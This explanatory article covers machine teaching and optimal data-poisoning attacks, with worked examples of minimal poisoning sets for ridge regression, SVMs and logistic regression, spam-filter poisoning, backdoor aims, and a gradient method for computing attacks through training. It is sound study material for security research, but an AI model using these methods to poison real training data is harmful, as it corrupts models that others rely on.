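# Machine teaching and optimal training-set attacks on machine learners

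## What is machine teaching, and how is a data poisoner a teacher?

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data so that a given learning algorithm produces a model picked in advance. Machine learning starts with the data and produces a model that fits them, so Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, calls machine teaching an inverse problem to machine learning. The person who chooses the data may be a tutor, an engineer or a criminal. When it is a criminal, the problem is usually called data poisoning or a training-set attack, but the mathematics is the same.

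### Two examples instead of a thousand

A learner, meaning an algorithm that turns a set of labelled examples into a model, can need far fewer examples when someone chooses them for it. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) illustrates this with numbers between 0 and 1, labelled "positive" if they are at or above a threshold θ* and "negative" if they are below it. The learner has to locate the threshold to within 0.001.

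If the examples arrive at random, the learner needs about 1,000 of them. Any threshold between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one fits the data perfectly, and with n random examples that gap is about 1/n wide. An active learner, which picks its own numbers and requests their labels, can use binary search. Each label rules out half of the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024.

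A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples. For θ* = 0.3, they are 0.2995, labelled negative, and 0.3005, labelled positive, and every threshold that fits both lies within 0.001 of θ*. For an error of one in a million, a learner would need about a million random examples or about twenty active queries, but the teacher would still need two examples. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that the size of this teaching set does not depend on the error.

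### The teacher's problem

Stating the problem in general takes a few definitions. A training set D is a collection of examples (x, y), where x is a list of numbers describing an item (its features) and y is the label. A model is a rule for predicting y from x, and a list of numbers θ, the parameters, fixes which rule it is. A loss function ℓ(x, y, θ) measures how badly the model θ does on one example. The squared difference between prediction and label is a common choice. Many learners pick the parameters that make the total loss plus a penalty as small as possible:

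$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y,\theta)+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$$

This procedure is called regularised risk minimisation. The penalty, or regulariser, keeps the parameters small to stop the model from fitting noise in the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ridge regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can) all have this form but use different losses.

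The target model θ* is the model that the teacher wants the learner to end up with. Zhu and colleagues then write the teaching problem as

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta)+\eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta=\text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

Teaching risk measures how far the learned model is from what the teacher wants, for example as the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*. Teaching cost is often the number of examples, and η sets the trade-off between the two. Most of the difficulty comes from the constraint, because the teacher controls only D and the learner computes θ̂ from it. When the learner also minimises an objective, the problem is bilevel, with one optimisation nested inside another.

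The problem also has two constrained versions. In the first, the teacher minimises the cost subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε. In the second, the teacher has a fixed budget B and minimises the risk subject to TeachingCost(D) ≤ B. If the learner must learn the target exactly and the cost is the number of examples, the first version gives the teaching dimension, which is the size of the smallest training set that teaches the target.

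The cost term can determine whether the teacher should show any examples at all. In one of Zhu's examples from 2013, the learner has to decide which of two bell curves its data come from. The curves are centred at −1/4 and 1/4, both with variance 1/2, and the learner starts by giving each a probability of one half. The teacher wants the learner to choose the left-hand curve. If we assume that the teacher may show only numbers between −1 and 1, the most persuasive example is −1, and n copies of it leave a risk of log(1 + e⁻ⁿ). With a cost of 0.1 per example, the sum of risk and cost is lowest at two copies. With a cost of 0.6 per example, the teacher does best to show nothing.

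### The learner as a decoder

The teacher already has the target model but still designs training data, because the data are often the only way to influence the learner. A geologist cannot copy a way of sorting rocks into a student's head, and a spammer usually cannot edit a spam filter's parameters, though anyone can send it email.

Zhu and colleagues compare machine teaching to sending a coded message. The message is θ*, the code words are training sets, and the learner is a decoder that the teacher cannot alter. The training sets that decode to θ* are its preimage, and the teacher searches them for the one that requires the least effort.

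The decoder determines which training sets belong to the preimage. For the linear model y = θx with target θ* = 1, ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, needs only the single example (1, 1). Ridge regression with one example returns θ̂ = xy/(x² + λ), so with λ = 1 the same example decodes to 1/2. The teacher has to overshoot by choosing a larger y. Both (1, 2) and (2, 2.5) decode to 1, and every nonzero x has exactly one y that works. If the teacher assumes λ = 1 but the true value is 2, the example (1, 2) decodes to 2/3 instead of 1.

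The example (1, 2) is also false, in the sense that the target model would give x = 1 the label 1. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must use the target's labels, from a lying teacher, who can give any item any label. Here only the lying teacher can teach the target exactly with a single example.

### From teacher to attacker

Mei and Zhu (2015) observe in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that the teacher's problem applies directly to an attacker.

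| Machine teaching | Training-set attack |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Attacker |
| Student | Victim, whose learner runs as usual |
| Target model θ* | A model that profits the attacker |
| Teaching risk | Attacker risk, R_A |
| Teaching cost | Attacker effort, E_A: how far the data have moved from the original |
| Teaching set, often built from nothing | Poisoned set D, usually made from an existing set D₀ |
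| Examples the teacher may use | Search space 𝒟: the training sets within the attacker's power |

In these terms the attacker solves

$$\min_{D\in\mathcal D,\,\hat\theta}\ R_A(\hat\theta)+E_A(D,D_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\hat\theta=A(D)$$

where A is the victim's learner. The effort term is there largely because small changes are harder to notice.

The existing data D₀ make the attacker's job harder than the teacher's. In the threshold example, two examples around 0.7 would teach the false threshold 0.7 to a learner with no other data. But suppose the learner already has 1,000 correctly labeled, evenly spread examples of the true threshold, 0.3, and chooses the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes. A threshold of 0.7 misclassifies the roughly 400 positives between 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker who can only add data therefore needs about 401 examples just below 0.7, falsely labeled negative,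 to make 0.7 the better choice. An attacker who can alter labels needs to flip only about 201 of the positives, the ones nearest 0.7, because each flip removes a mistake from threshold 0.7 and adds one to threshold 0.3. An attacker who can also delete data could remove all 400 and add a single falsely labeled negative just below 0.7.

### What the attacker can touch, and why

Poisoning changes the data used to train a model, whereas test-time attacks, also called evasion, change the input to a model that is already trained. For example, an attacker might alter a few pixels in an image of a stop sign so that a classifier reads it as a yield sign. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls poisoning attacks causative and test-time attacks exploratory. Poisoning is harder to compute, because every candidate change to the data has to pass through the learning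 algorithm before its effect is visible. Its effect also lasts longer. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that poisoning changes the model's behaviour from then on.

Adding data is usually the realistic option. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, remark that an attacker can rarely access a training database directly but can often contribute to it, for instance by submitting malware samples to a collection that a detector later trains on. Altering existing data is also possible when the dataset is a list of web links. According to *SAGE*, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images, by buying expired domains that the list still pointed to. Mei and Zhu also allow deletion, with at most B items differing between D and D₀. Strictly counted, an altered item adds two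 differences, one for the old version and one for the new.

Attackers may also be limited in their control over labels. Some can attach any label they like, but others control only the content, and somebody else labels it, as when antivirus software labels the files that people upload. An attack that works under this restriction is called a clean-label attack. In the threshold example, adding correctly labelled numbers achieves nothing, because they are all consistent with a threshold of 0.3. An attacker has more options with images, because many pixel values can be changed slightly without changing how a person would label the picture.

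The aims vary even more than the means:

- *A whole model.* The attacker wants particular parameters θ*, as a teacher does.
- *Overall error.* The attacker wants the model to be useless.
- *A subpopulation.* The attacker wants errors on one group of inputs, such as all records that share certain features.
- *A single input.* The attacker wants one particular item to get a particular wrong label.
- *A backdoor.* The attacker wants errors only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that this aim requires control of both the training data and the later input.

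All of these fit the general problem with a suitable choice of attacker risk. For a single input, the risk can be zero if the model gives the label the attacker wants and infinite otherwise. This formula does not include target parameters.

Early attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, show two of these aims in practice. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues sent the filter spam stuffed with ordinary words, so that it learned to treat those words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, it blocked so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. That 1% share understates how much text the attack added, because the messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. In a second attack,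 the researchers tried to block one specific message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam that contained its likely words. When they could guess only 30% of the words, 300 attack messages changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

The term "availability attack" does not have a single agreed meaning. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack that makes a filter block legitimate input, whether one message or all of them. NIST and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) use it for poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance.

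### Why assume that the attacker knows the algorithm?

The optimisation problem above contains the victim's learner A, so an attacker must know A to solve it as written. Mei and Zhu assume this knowledge, calling the assumption strong but a starting point. Biggio and colleagues assume the attacker also has the training data. They admit this is generally unrealistic, though a similar dataset could be used instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) even assumes the attacker knows the parameter values at every step of training.

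Assuming a fully informed attacker is partly a habit of computer security, where, as Barreno and colleagues say, it is better to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. The assumption also has a logical basis, because if an attack is optimal, no attacker who knows less can achieve the same goal with less effort, given the same access to the data. A defence that works against the fully informed attacker therefore also works against less informed ones.

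Even when an optimal attack takes little effort, a real attacker who is unsure of λ or of the other training data may be unable to find it. In the ridge example, a wrong guess keeps the learner from reaching the intended model. Some work therefore assumes that the attacker knows less. The attacker in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) knows what kind of model the victim will fit, but not the loss or the training procedure, and can only flip labels.

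### How teaching theory met computer security

Machine teaching and data poisoning began as separate lines of research. In the 1990s, learning theorists studied how few examples a helpful teacher needs, mostly for idealised learners that keep every hypothesis consistent with the data. Security researchers started with attacks on particular systems. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and the SpamBayes work followed in 2008. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues computed poisoned examples for support vector machines by moving a point step by step in whichever direction raised the victim's error. Xiaojin Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, connected the two lines. Zhu's 2013 paper formulated teaching as an optimisation problem, showed that the older teaching dimension was a special case, and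 named an adversary as one possible teacher, but its algorithm covered only a narrow family of probabilistic models. Two years later, Mei and Zhu recast the problem as bilevel optimisation and computed attacks on support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression.

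## How few examples can teach a learner a chosen model?

The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set that teaches a learner a target model exactly. Shinohara and Miyano introduced the idea in 1991, and Goldman and Kearns did so independently in 1995. For an attacker who supplies the whole training set, it is also the size of the smallest successful attack. It depends on the learner as well as the target, but the original definition covered only one kind of learner.

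### Teaching by elimination

The classical definition assumes a version-space learner, which keeps only the hypotheses consistent with the data. A teaching set for this learner must therefore rule out every hypothesis except the target. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest teaching dimension of any hypothesis in it.

Liu and Zhu illustrate this in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) with thresholds on the integers 1 to 10. The classifier with threshold θ labels x positive if x ≥ θ and negative otherwise. There are eleven such classifiers, because θ = 11 labels everything negative. To teach θ = 9, the teacher shows 8, labelled negative, and 9, labelled positive. The first example rules out every threshold up to 8, and the second rules out 10 and 11. No single example does both, so the teaching dimension of this target is 2. The two extreme thresholds need only one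 example each. Showing 1 labelled positive leaves only θ = 1, and showing 10 labelled negative leaves only θ = 11.

Now let x and θ be any real numbers. However close together the teacher places a negative and a positive example, infinitely many thresholds still fit between them. No finite training set leaves exactly one, so every target has an infinite teaching dimension. (The teacher in the earlier example could stop at two because an error of 0.001 was acceptable.)

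A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which allows no training errors, can learn a real-valued threshold θ* exactly from two examples. It puts the boundary where the margin is widest, which is the midpoint for two points on a line with opposite labels, so examples at θ* − ε and θ* + ε teach θ*. The version-space learner has no such rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit the examples.

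Liu and Zhu repair the definition of teaching dimension by including the learner in it. They write TD(θ*, A) for the size of the smallest training set D with A(D) = {θ*}, where A is the learning algorithm. If A returns the whole version space, TD(θ*, A) is the classical teaching dimension. If A minimises a regularised loss, it is finite for the common linear learners, and calculus is enough to find it.

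### Two lower bounds

A linear learner uses an example x only through its score xᵀθ, the sum of its features weighted by the parameters. Liu and Zhu consider learners that minimise

$$f(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i^{\top}\theta,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^{\top}A\,\theta$$

The matrix A determines which directions in parameter space the penalty covers. With the usual penalty, A is the identity matrix and the second term is (λ/2)‖θ‖². The factor ½ is a convention, but the counts below depend on it.

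If θ* minimises f, the slope of f at θ* must be zero. This is the KKT condition for the problem:

$$-\lambda A\theta^{*}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,x_i$$

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i as its score changes. (Where the loss has a corner, gᵢ can be any slope between those on the two sides.) The penalty pulls the parameters towards zero, and the examples have to balance that pull exactly. Both lower bounds follow from this equation.

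The first bound counts degrees of freedom. Suppose that neither the penalty nor the examples cover some direction δ, so that Aδ = 0 and xᵢᵀδ = 0 for every i. Then θ* + δ has the same scores and the same penalty as θ*, the two models tie, and the learner has no unique answer. To avoid ties, the examples have to span the directions that A leaves out, which takes at least d − rank(A) examples for d parameters. If Aθ* is not zero, the teacher needs one more. The KKT condition then puts Aθ* in the span of the examples, although the penalty already covers that direction, so one dimension counts twice. The bound becomes

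$$n\ \ge\ d-\operatorname{rank}(A)+1$$

With a penalty on every parameter, the lower bound is 1, regardless of the number of features. With no penalty, as in ordinary least squares, A is zero and the bound is d, the number of parameters. A least-squares model with 100 parameters therefore needs at least 100 examples, while a fully regularised model may need only one, because the penalty determines the parameters in every direction that the data don't constrain.

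The second bound depends on the strength of the regularisation. Take A to be the identity, multiply both sides of the KKT condition by θ*, and write zᵢ for the target's score xᵢᵀθ* on example i:

$$\lambda\|\theta^{*}\|^{2}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(-g_i z_i)$$

The target and λ fix the left side. If c is the most that one example can add to the right side, the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖²/c examples. The value of c depends on the loss:

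- *Squared loss, ½(z − y)².* An example adds (y − z)z, which has no upper limit if the teacher can make y as large as necessary. The bound is then empty.
- *Hinge loss, max(1 − yz, 0), used by the SVM.* An example adds yz as long as yz is below 1, and nothing once yz is above 1, where the loss is flat. So c = 1.
- *Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)).* With t = yz, an example adds t/(1 + eᵗ). This peaks at about 0.2785, when t is about 1.28, so c ≈ 0.2785.

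An SVM therefore needs at least λ‖θ*‖² examples, and logistic regression needs about 3.6 times as many, before rounding up.

### Teaching sets that meet the bounds

For learners without a bias term (a constant added to the score), Liu and Zhu construct teaching sets of exactly these sizes, which proves that the bounds are the teaching dimensions. In all three constructions, the examples point in the direction of θ*. For example, if λ = 0.1 and θ* = (3, 4), then ‖θ*‖² = 25 and λ‖θ*‖² = 2.5.

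**Ridge regression needs one example.** The teacher can use x = aθ* with label y = a‖θ*‖² + λ/a, for any nonzero a. If θ* = (3, 4), λ = 0.1 and a = 1, the example is x = (3, 4) with y = 25.1. Ridge regression with one example returns xy/(‖x‖² + λ), which here is (3, 4) × 25.1/25.1 = (3, 4), the target.

The target model would give this x the value 25, so the label differs from that value by 0.1 to offset the shrinkage, as in the earlier example with one feature. With a label of 25, the learner would return about (2.988, 3.984). Adding more examples labeled by the target model would not make the result exact, because when every label matches the target model, every error at θ* is zero, so every gᵢ is zero and nothing balances the penalty.

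To teach ridge regression with one example, the teacher must also be free to choose any label. If the labels can only be 1 or −1, an example can add at most ¼ to the sum, so the teacher needs at least 2.5/0.25 = 10 examples. Ten copies of (0.06, 0.08), labelled 1, are enough.

**The SVM needs three examples**, which is 2.5 rounded up. All three are identical, each equal to λθ*/3 = (0.1, 0.133) and labelled positive. Each has a score of 0.3 + 0.533 = 0.833 under the target. This is below 1, so the hinge loss has slope −1 on each example. Together the examples pull the parameters by 3 × (0.1, 0.133) = (0.3, 0.4), which balances the penalty's pull of 0.1 × (3, 4) = (0.3, 0.4) in the opposite direction. Because the penalised objective is strictly convex, no other model does as well. Two examples are too few because each adds at most 1 to a sum that has to reach 2.5.

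Liu and Zhu remark that optimal teaching sets can look unusual, and three copies of one point would stand out. But any three positive examples that add up to (0.3, 0.4) teach the same model, as long as each has a target score below 1. They can be different points, such as (0.2, 0.06), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.24).

**Logistic regression needs nine examples.** Dividing 2.5 by 0.2785 gives 8.98, which rounds up to nine. The teacher can use nine copies of (0.144, 0.192), labelled positive. Each has a score of 1.2, where the logistic loss has slope −1/(1 + e^1.2) ≈ −0.2315. Multiplying (0.144, 0.192) by 9 × 0.2315 again gives (0.3, 0.4).

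Unlike the ridge example, the SVM and logistic sets have labels that match the target model, which also classifies these points as positive. A teacher who cannot choose the labels could still use these sets, provided that whoever labels them agrees with the target about these few points.

### With a bias term, or for the boundary only

Most practical classifiers add a bias b to the score and leave it out of the penalty. The model is then [w; b], where w is the weight vector. The KKT condition gains an extra equation requiring the slopes gᵢ to sum to zero. For a classifier, the slopes from the positive examples must cancel those from the negative examples, so the teacher needs both kinds. Liu and Zhu's teaching sets for the SVM and logistic regression consist of equal numbers of identical positives and identical negatives, placed on opposite sides of the boundary.

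| Goal | Bias term | Ridge | SVM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters | No | 1 | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785⌉ |
| Exact parameters | Yes | 2 | 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | at most 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.557⌉ |
| Decision boundary only | No | – | 1 | 1 |
| Decision boundary only | Yes | – | 2 | 2 |

The half-brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and the target weights are not zero. Ridge regression has no entry for the boundary because it predicts numbers instead of classes.

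For w* = (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, the second row gives 2, 4 and at most 10. Liu and Zhu proved lower bounds of 3 for the SVM and 9 for logistic regression, and left open whether the last example is ever necessary. For the SVM it is, because no example pulls with a force greater than 1 and the pulls must total at least λ‖w*‖². The two classes pull equally hard, so each must supply at least half the total and needs at least ⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ examples. The SVM entry in the table is therefore exact.

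The counts in the last two rows are smaller because many parameter vectors share a boundary. The models (3, 4) and (1.8, 2.4) classify every point identically, but the second has a squared length of 9, and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 rounds up to one example. The point (0.18, 0.24), labelled positive, teaches the SVM this shorter model and therefore the same boundary. Scaling the target down this way always minimizes the count.

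With a bias term, the minimum is one example on each side of the boundary, but for a regularised SVM the two examples can't be too close together. They teach it the boundary at their midpoint only if they are at least √(2λ) apart, or about 0.45 for λ = 0.1. If they are closer, both have some loss, and a range of boundaries is equally optimal.

An attacker who wants particular classifications usually needs to teach the learner only the decision boundary. Two examples are enough to do this when the training set starts empty, for any number of features and any λ. Clean data already in the set can greatly increase the number needed.

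### Is a richer class harder to teach?

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the usual measure of how hard a class of classifiers is to learn from random data. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a classifier for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. For a class of VC dimension d, a learner needs on the order of d/ε random examples to reach error ε.

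Linear separators with a bias have VC dimension d + 1 in a space of d features, or 1,001 when there are 1,000 features. Yet two examples are enough to teach an SVM any of these separators because, as Liu and Zhu explain, two points specify the plane halfway between them in any number of dimensions.

The classical teaching dimension can be far larger or far smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose at most one item in a batch of 1,000 is faulty. The class has 1,001 hypotheses: one for each possible faulty item and one for "none". Its VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis labels two items faulty. But to teach a version-space learner that nothing is faulty, the teacher has to show all 1,000 items, since any item left out might be the faulty one.

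The VC dimension can also be much larger than the number of examples a teacher needs. Suppose the hypotheses are all 1,024 ways of labelling ten items, and each hypothesis has an extra item that it alone labels positive. The VC dimension is 10, but the teacher can identify any hypothesis with one example, by showing its extra item labelled positive.

Goldman and Kearns proved limits on how far the two quantities can diverge. For a finite class H with VC dimension VC(H),

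$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)}{\log_2|H|}\ \le\ \mathrm{TD}(H)\ \le\ \mathrm{VC}(H)+|H|-2^{\mathrm{VC}(H)}$$

The batch of items exactly meets its upper limit of 1 + 1,001 − 2 = 1,000, and the class of 1,024 hypotheses exactly meets its lower limit of 10/10 = 1.

### Learners that expect a teacher

The learner in the batch example needs to see so many items because it draws no conclusion from what the teacher leaves out. A person who knew that a helpful teacher was choosing the items, and saw no faulty one, would conclude that there were none, because the teacher would have shown it.

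Recursive teaching formalises this idea. The teacher first finds the hypotheses that are easiest to teach and removes them from the class, then finds the easiest of those left, and so on. Each hypothesis needs to be distinguished only from those not yet removed. The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the largest number of examples any hypothesis needs under this scheme. In the batch, one example teaches each faulty-item hypothesis. Once these are removed, only "none" remains and it needs no examples, so the RTD is 1 instead of 1,000.

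Preference-based teaching reaches the same result by ranking the hypotheses. The learner picks the highest-ranked one that fits the data, so the teacher doesn't need to rule out hypotheses ranked below the target. The two models give the same dimension on finite classes, according to *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (Simon, 2025). A hard-margin SVM also ranks hypotheses, by width of margin, but preference-based teaching lets the teacher and learner agree in advance on whichever ranking requires the fewest examples.

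An attacker cannot count on such an agreement. Zhu and colleagues note that in most teaching settings, including attacks, the learner does not anticipate a teacher. The dimensions for cooperative learners are therefore of little use for estimating the size of an attack on an ordinary learner, but they do connect teaching with learning from random data.

In 2017, Hu, Wu, Li and Wang proved that the recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is at most a constant times the square of the VC dimension. Simon and Zilles (2015), in *Open Problem*, had asked whether a linear bound holds. The constant in such a bound would have to be at least 5/3, because there is a known class whose RTD is 5/3 times its VC dimension. *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression* (Doliwa, Fan and colleagues, 2014) lists families whose RTD never exceeds their VC dimension, including classes of VC dimension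 1 and classes in which the intersection of any two concepts is also a concept. Simon added two families built from graphs, but in February 2025 still described the general question as open.

This question still appears to be open. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) cites the quadratic bound and no better one. Its own result concerns the related problem of sample compression, which is how many examples from a labelled sample one must keep to recover all its labels. For points labelled by a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, four are enough, one positive example for each side. Cai and colleagues proved that O(d² log² d) examples are enough for every class of VC dimension d, where the best earlier bound was exponential in d. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof.

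This does not settle the teaching question, because a recursive teacher can choose examples from the whole domain and adapt the order of the hypotheses to the class, while a compressor has to choose from the sample it receives. Chernikov (2026) confirms in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that the linear bound for compression also remains open.

Non-clashing teaching is a looser kind of cooperation, which requires only that no two hypotheses both fit their combined teaching sets. It needs the fewest examples of any form of teaching that satisfies a standard rule against collusion, meaning private codes such as "the fifth item stands for the fifth hypothesis". *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) presents a proof that the dimension of non-clashing teaching never exceeds the VC dimension. The proof cannot be correct as it stands.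 Its construction removes hypotheses in rounds, using teaching sets no larger than the VC dimension. That would be a recursive teaching plan, so the RTD could never exceed the VC dimension either, but it does in the class with ratio 5/3. Khazaliya and Kuske (2026), who proved the bound for one family of classes, still call the general question open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*.

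### Other learners, and labels the teacher does not control

Outside linear models, the number of examples needed can again depend on the number of features. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that fits a bell curve in d dimensions by computing the mean and covariance of its data. The teacher needs d + 1 points, placed at the corners of a suitably scaled and centred tetrahedron or its d-dimensional equivalent. In one dimension, the points 8 and 12 teach a mean of 10 and a variance of 8 if the learner computes variance by dividing by n − 1.

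Liu and Zhu suggest extending their analysis to nonlinear learners through kernels, which amount to fitting a linear model to transformed features. The lower bounds carry over, but the constructions may not, because they need an input whose transformed features point along θ*. For example, suppose an SVM without a bias term uses the features (x, x²), and the target depends only on x², so θ* points along (0, 1). No single input has features in that direction, so the teacher needs at least two inputs, such as 1 and −1, whose first features cancel.

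*Identifiability and Order-Dimension Limits of In-Context Learning on Partial Orders* (2026) applies the classical definition to prompts for language models, to find how many labelled comparisons a prompt must contain to determine an ordering of a known set of items. If the ordering is a complete ranking of ten items, nine comparisons between neighbours imply all the rest. If no item ranks above any other, the prompt must label all 90 possible relations as false, because any one left out might hold. These counts assume an ideal learner that keeps every ordering consistent with the examples, and a real model may need more examples or generalise from fewer.

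In all these settings, the teacher chooses the labels or agrees with them. Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, study a teacher who neither chooses the labels nor agrees with them. The teacher is a litigator who brings cases to a high court, which decides them by its own rule f*. A lower court then uses a known algorithm to learn a rule from these precedents. The litigator wants the lower court to learn a different rule, g, but can influence it only by choosing which cases to bring.

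When the lower court uses a hard-margin SVM, two correctly decided cases can teach it a rule that the high court rejects. Suppose each case has two features, and the high court rules for the plaintiff whenever the first is at least zero. The litigator brings (0.1, 0.2), which the plaintiff wins, and (−0.1, −0.2), which the plaintiff loses. The SVM draws its boundary halfway between them and learns to favour the plaintiff when x₁ + 2x₂ is at least zero. The lower court will therefore decide (−1, 1) for the plaintiff, while the high court would decide it for the defendant. If future cases are spread evenly in all directions, the two courts disagree on about 35% of them.

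Dutz and colleagues characterise exactly which rules g an SVM can be taught. If the boundaries of g and the high court's rule f* cross, the directions in which the two rules favour the plaintiff must be less than 90 degrees apart. This is because the SVM's weights combine the decided cases, counting those the plaintiff won positively and those the plaintiff lost negatively, so the weights always point at least partly in the high court's direction. No precedent may lie on the boundary of g or in the region where g and f* disagree.

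If the boundaries are parallel and the rules point the same way, the litigator can shift the boundary instead. For example, with one feature, a high-court threshold of 0.3 and a goal of 0.7, the litigator can use a losing case at 0.2 and a winning case at 1.2, because their midpoint is 0.7. This works only if there is no precedent within 0.4 of the goal. Whenever the goal is reachable, two cases are enough.

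Precedents from an earlier high court may conflict with the current court's views. Dutz and colleagues assume that the court discards such precedents only when no linear rule can fit them all together with a new ruling, and then only as many as necessary. The litigator may therefore need extra cases to make the court discard old ones. The total is still at most 2d + 1 cases, or 21 for ten features, provided that g meets the same conditions for all the precedents, including those the current court would decide differently.

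Choosing the cases is harder when the lower court instead gives each new case the same ruling as the most similar precedent. Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator may gain by bringing a case that is certain to lose. They also construct an example where adding any one case moves the lower court further from g, but adding several together makes it match g exactly. A litigator who picks the best case one at a time would therefore bring none. For cases with one feature, they give an algorithm that finds the best selection from a fixed pool by building it from left to right.

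## How is the best alteration of an existing training set computed?

An attacker who must alter someone else's training set can rarely write the best attack as a formula, although a teacher who starts with an empty set often can. Mei and Zhu therefore compute it step by step. Starting from the original data D₀, they find the small change that most improves the attacker's objective, make it, retrain the victim's model and repeat. The hard part is predicting how a change in the data will change the trained model.

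### A gradient that passes through training

When there is a target model θ* and the attacker may change only the features X, Mei and Zhu measure both attacker risk and attacker effort by squared distance:

$$\min_{X}\ \tfrac12\|\hat\theta-\theta^{*}\|^{2}+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|X-X_0\|^{2}$$

Here ρ is the penalty for altering the data. Bilevel problems like this one are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently. The attacker's objective can rise and fall repeatedly as the data change, even when training is easy.

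Mei and Zhu make two assumptions to get around this. The attacker's changes must be continuous, like nudging a measurement, rather than discrete, like swapping "spam" for "not spam". The learner's objective O_L must also be convex and regular, so that its KKT conditions are enough to identify the trained model. The attacker can then replace the instruction "train on D" with those conditions. For a learner without constraints, they only require that the slope of the objective be zero:

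$$f(D,\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,O_L(D,\theta)=0$$

The bilevel problem is now an ordinary optimisation problem over D and θ with an equation as its constraint. If the learner has constraints, we must also solve for multipliers, but the method is the same.

There is usually still no formula for θ in terms of D, but the attacker needs only its derivative. If the data change slightly, θ has to change by exactly enough to keep f at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into

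$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial D}=-\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial D}$$

provided that the matrix in brackets is invertible. That matrix is the curvature of the training objective. Where the objective is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move the model a long way.

By the chain rule, the attacker multiplies this derivative by the gradient of the risk and adds the gradient of the effort. Each round of the attack then has three steps:

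1. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the data.
2. Move the data a small distance against the gradient. If this produces a dataset outside the attacker's power, replace it with the nearest permitted one (the projection).
3. Retrain the model on the new data.

The one-example ridge regression from earlier can be worked by hand. With x = 1, y = 1 and λ = 1, the learner returns θ = 1/2, and the attacker wants θ* = 1. Suppose the attacker can change y, with no penalty for effort. The KKT condition is x(θx − y) + λθ = 0, or 2θ − y = 0, so θ moves by half as much as y. The gradient of the risk ½(θ − 1)² with respect to y is (θ − 1)/2 = −0.25. A gradient descent step of size 1 raises y to 1.25, and retraining gives θ = 0.625. The next step gives y ≈ 1.44 and θ ≈ 0.72, and the sequence converges to y = 2 and θ = 1.

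If no label may exceed 1.5, the third step takes y to about 1.58, the projection returns it to 1.5, and the attack ends with θ = 0.75. If there is instead no limit but an effort penalty of (ρ/2)(y − 1)² with ρ = 0.1, the best attack has y ≈ 1.71 and θ ≈ 0.86, because moving θ closer to the target would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the loss from missing the target.

An attacker who could change only x would be stuck at the starting point, x = 1. With y = 1, the learner returns x/(x² + 1), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at x = 1, so the derivative there is zero.

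### Which points move a support vector machine?

Mei and Zhu's SVM minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss. Its KKT conditions express the weights as a sum over the training points,

$$w=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,x_i,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le C$$

A point that the model classifies correctly and that lies outside the margin has αᵢ = 0. A point that incurs loss has αᵢ = C, and a point exactly on the margin can have any value from 0 to C. Biggio and colleagues call these reserve, error and margin points. Reserve points contribute nothing to the sum, so moving one slightly doesn't affect the model. An attacker should therefore change only the other points, the support vectors.

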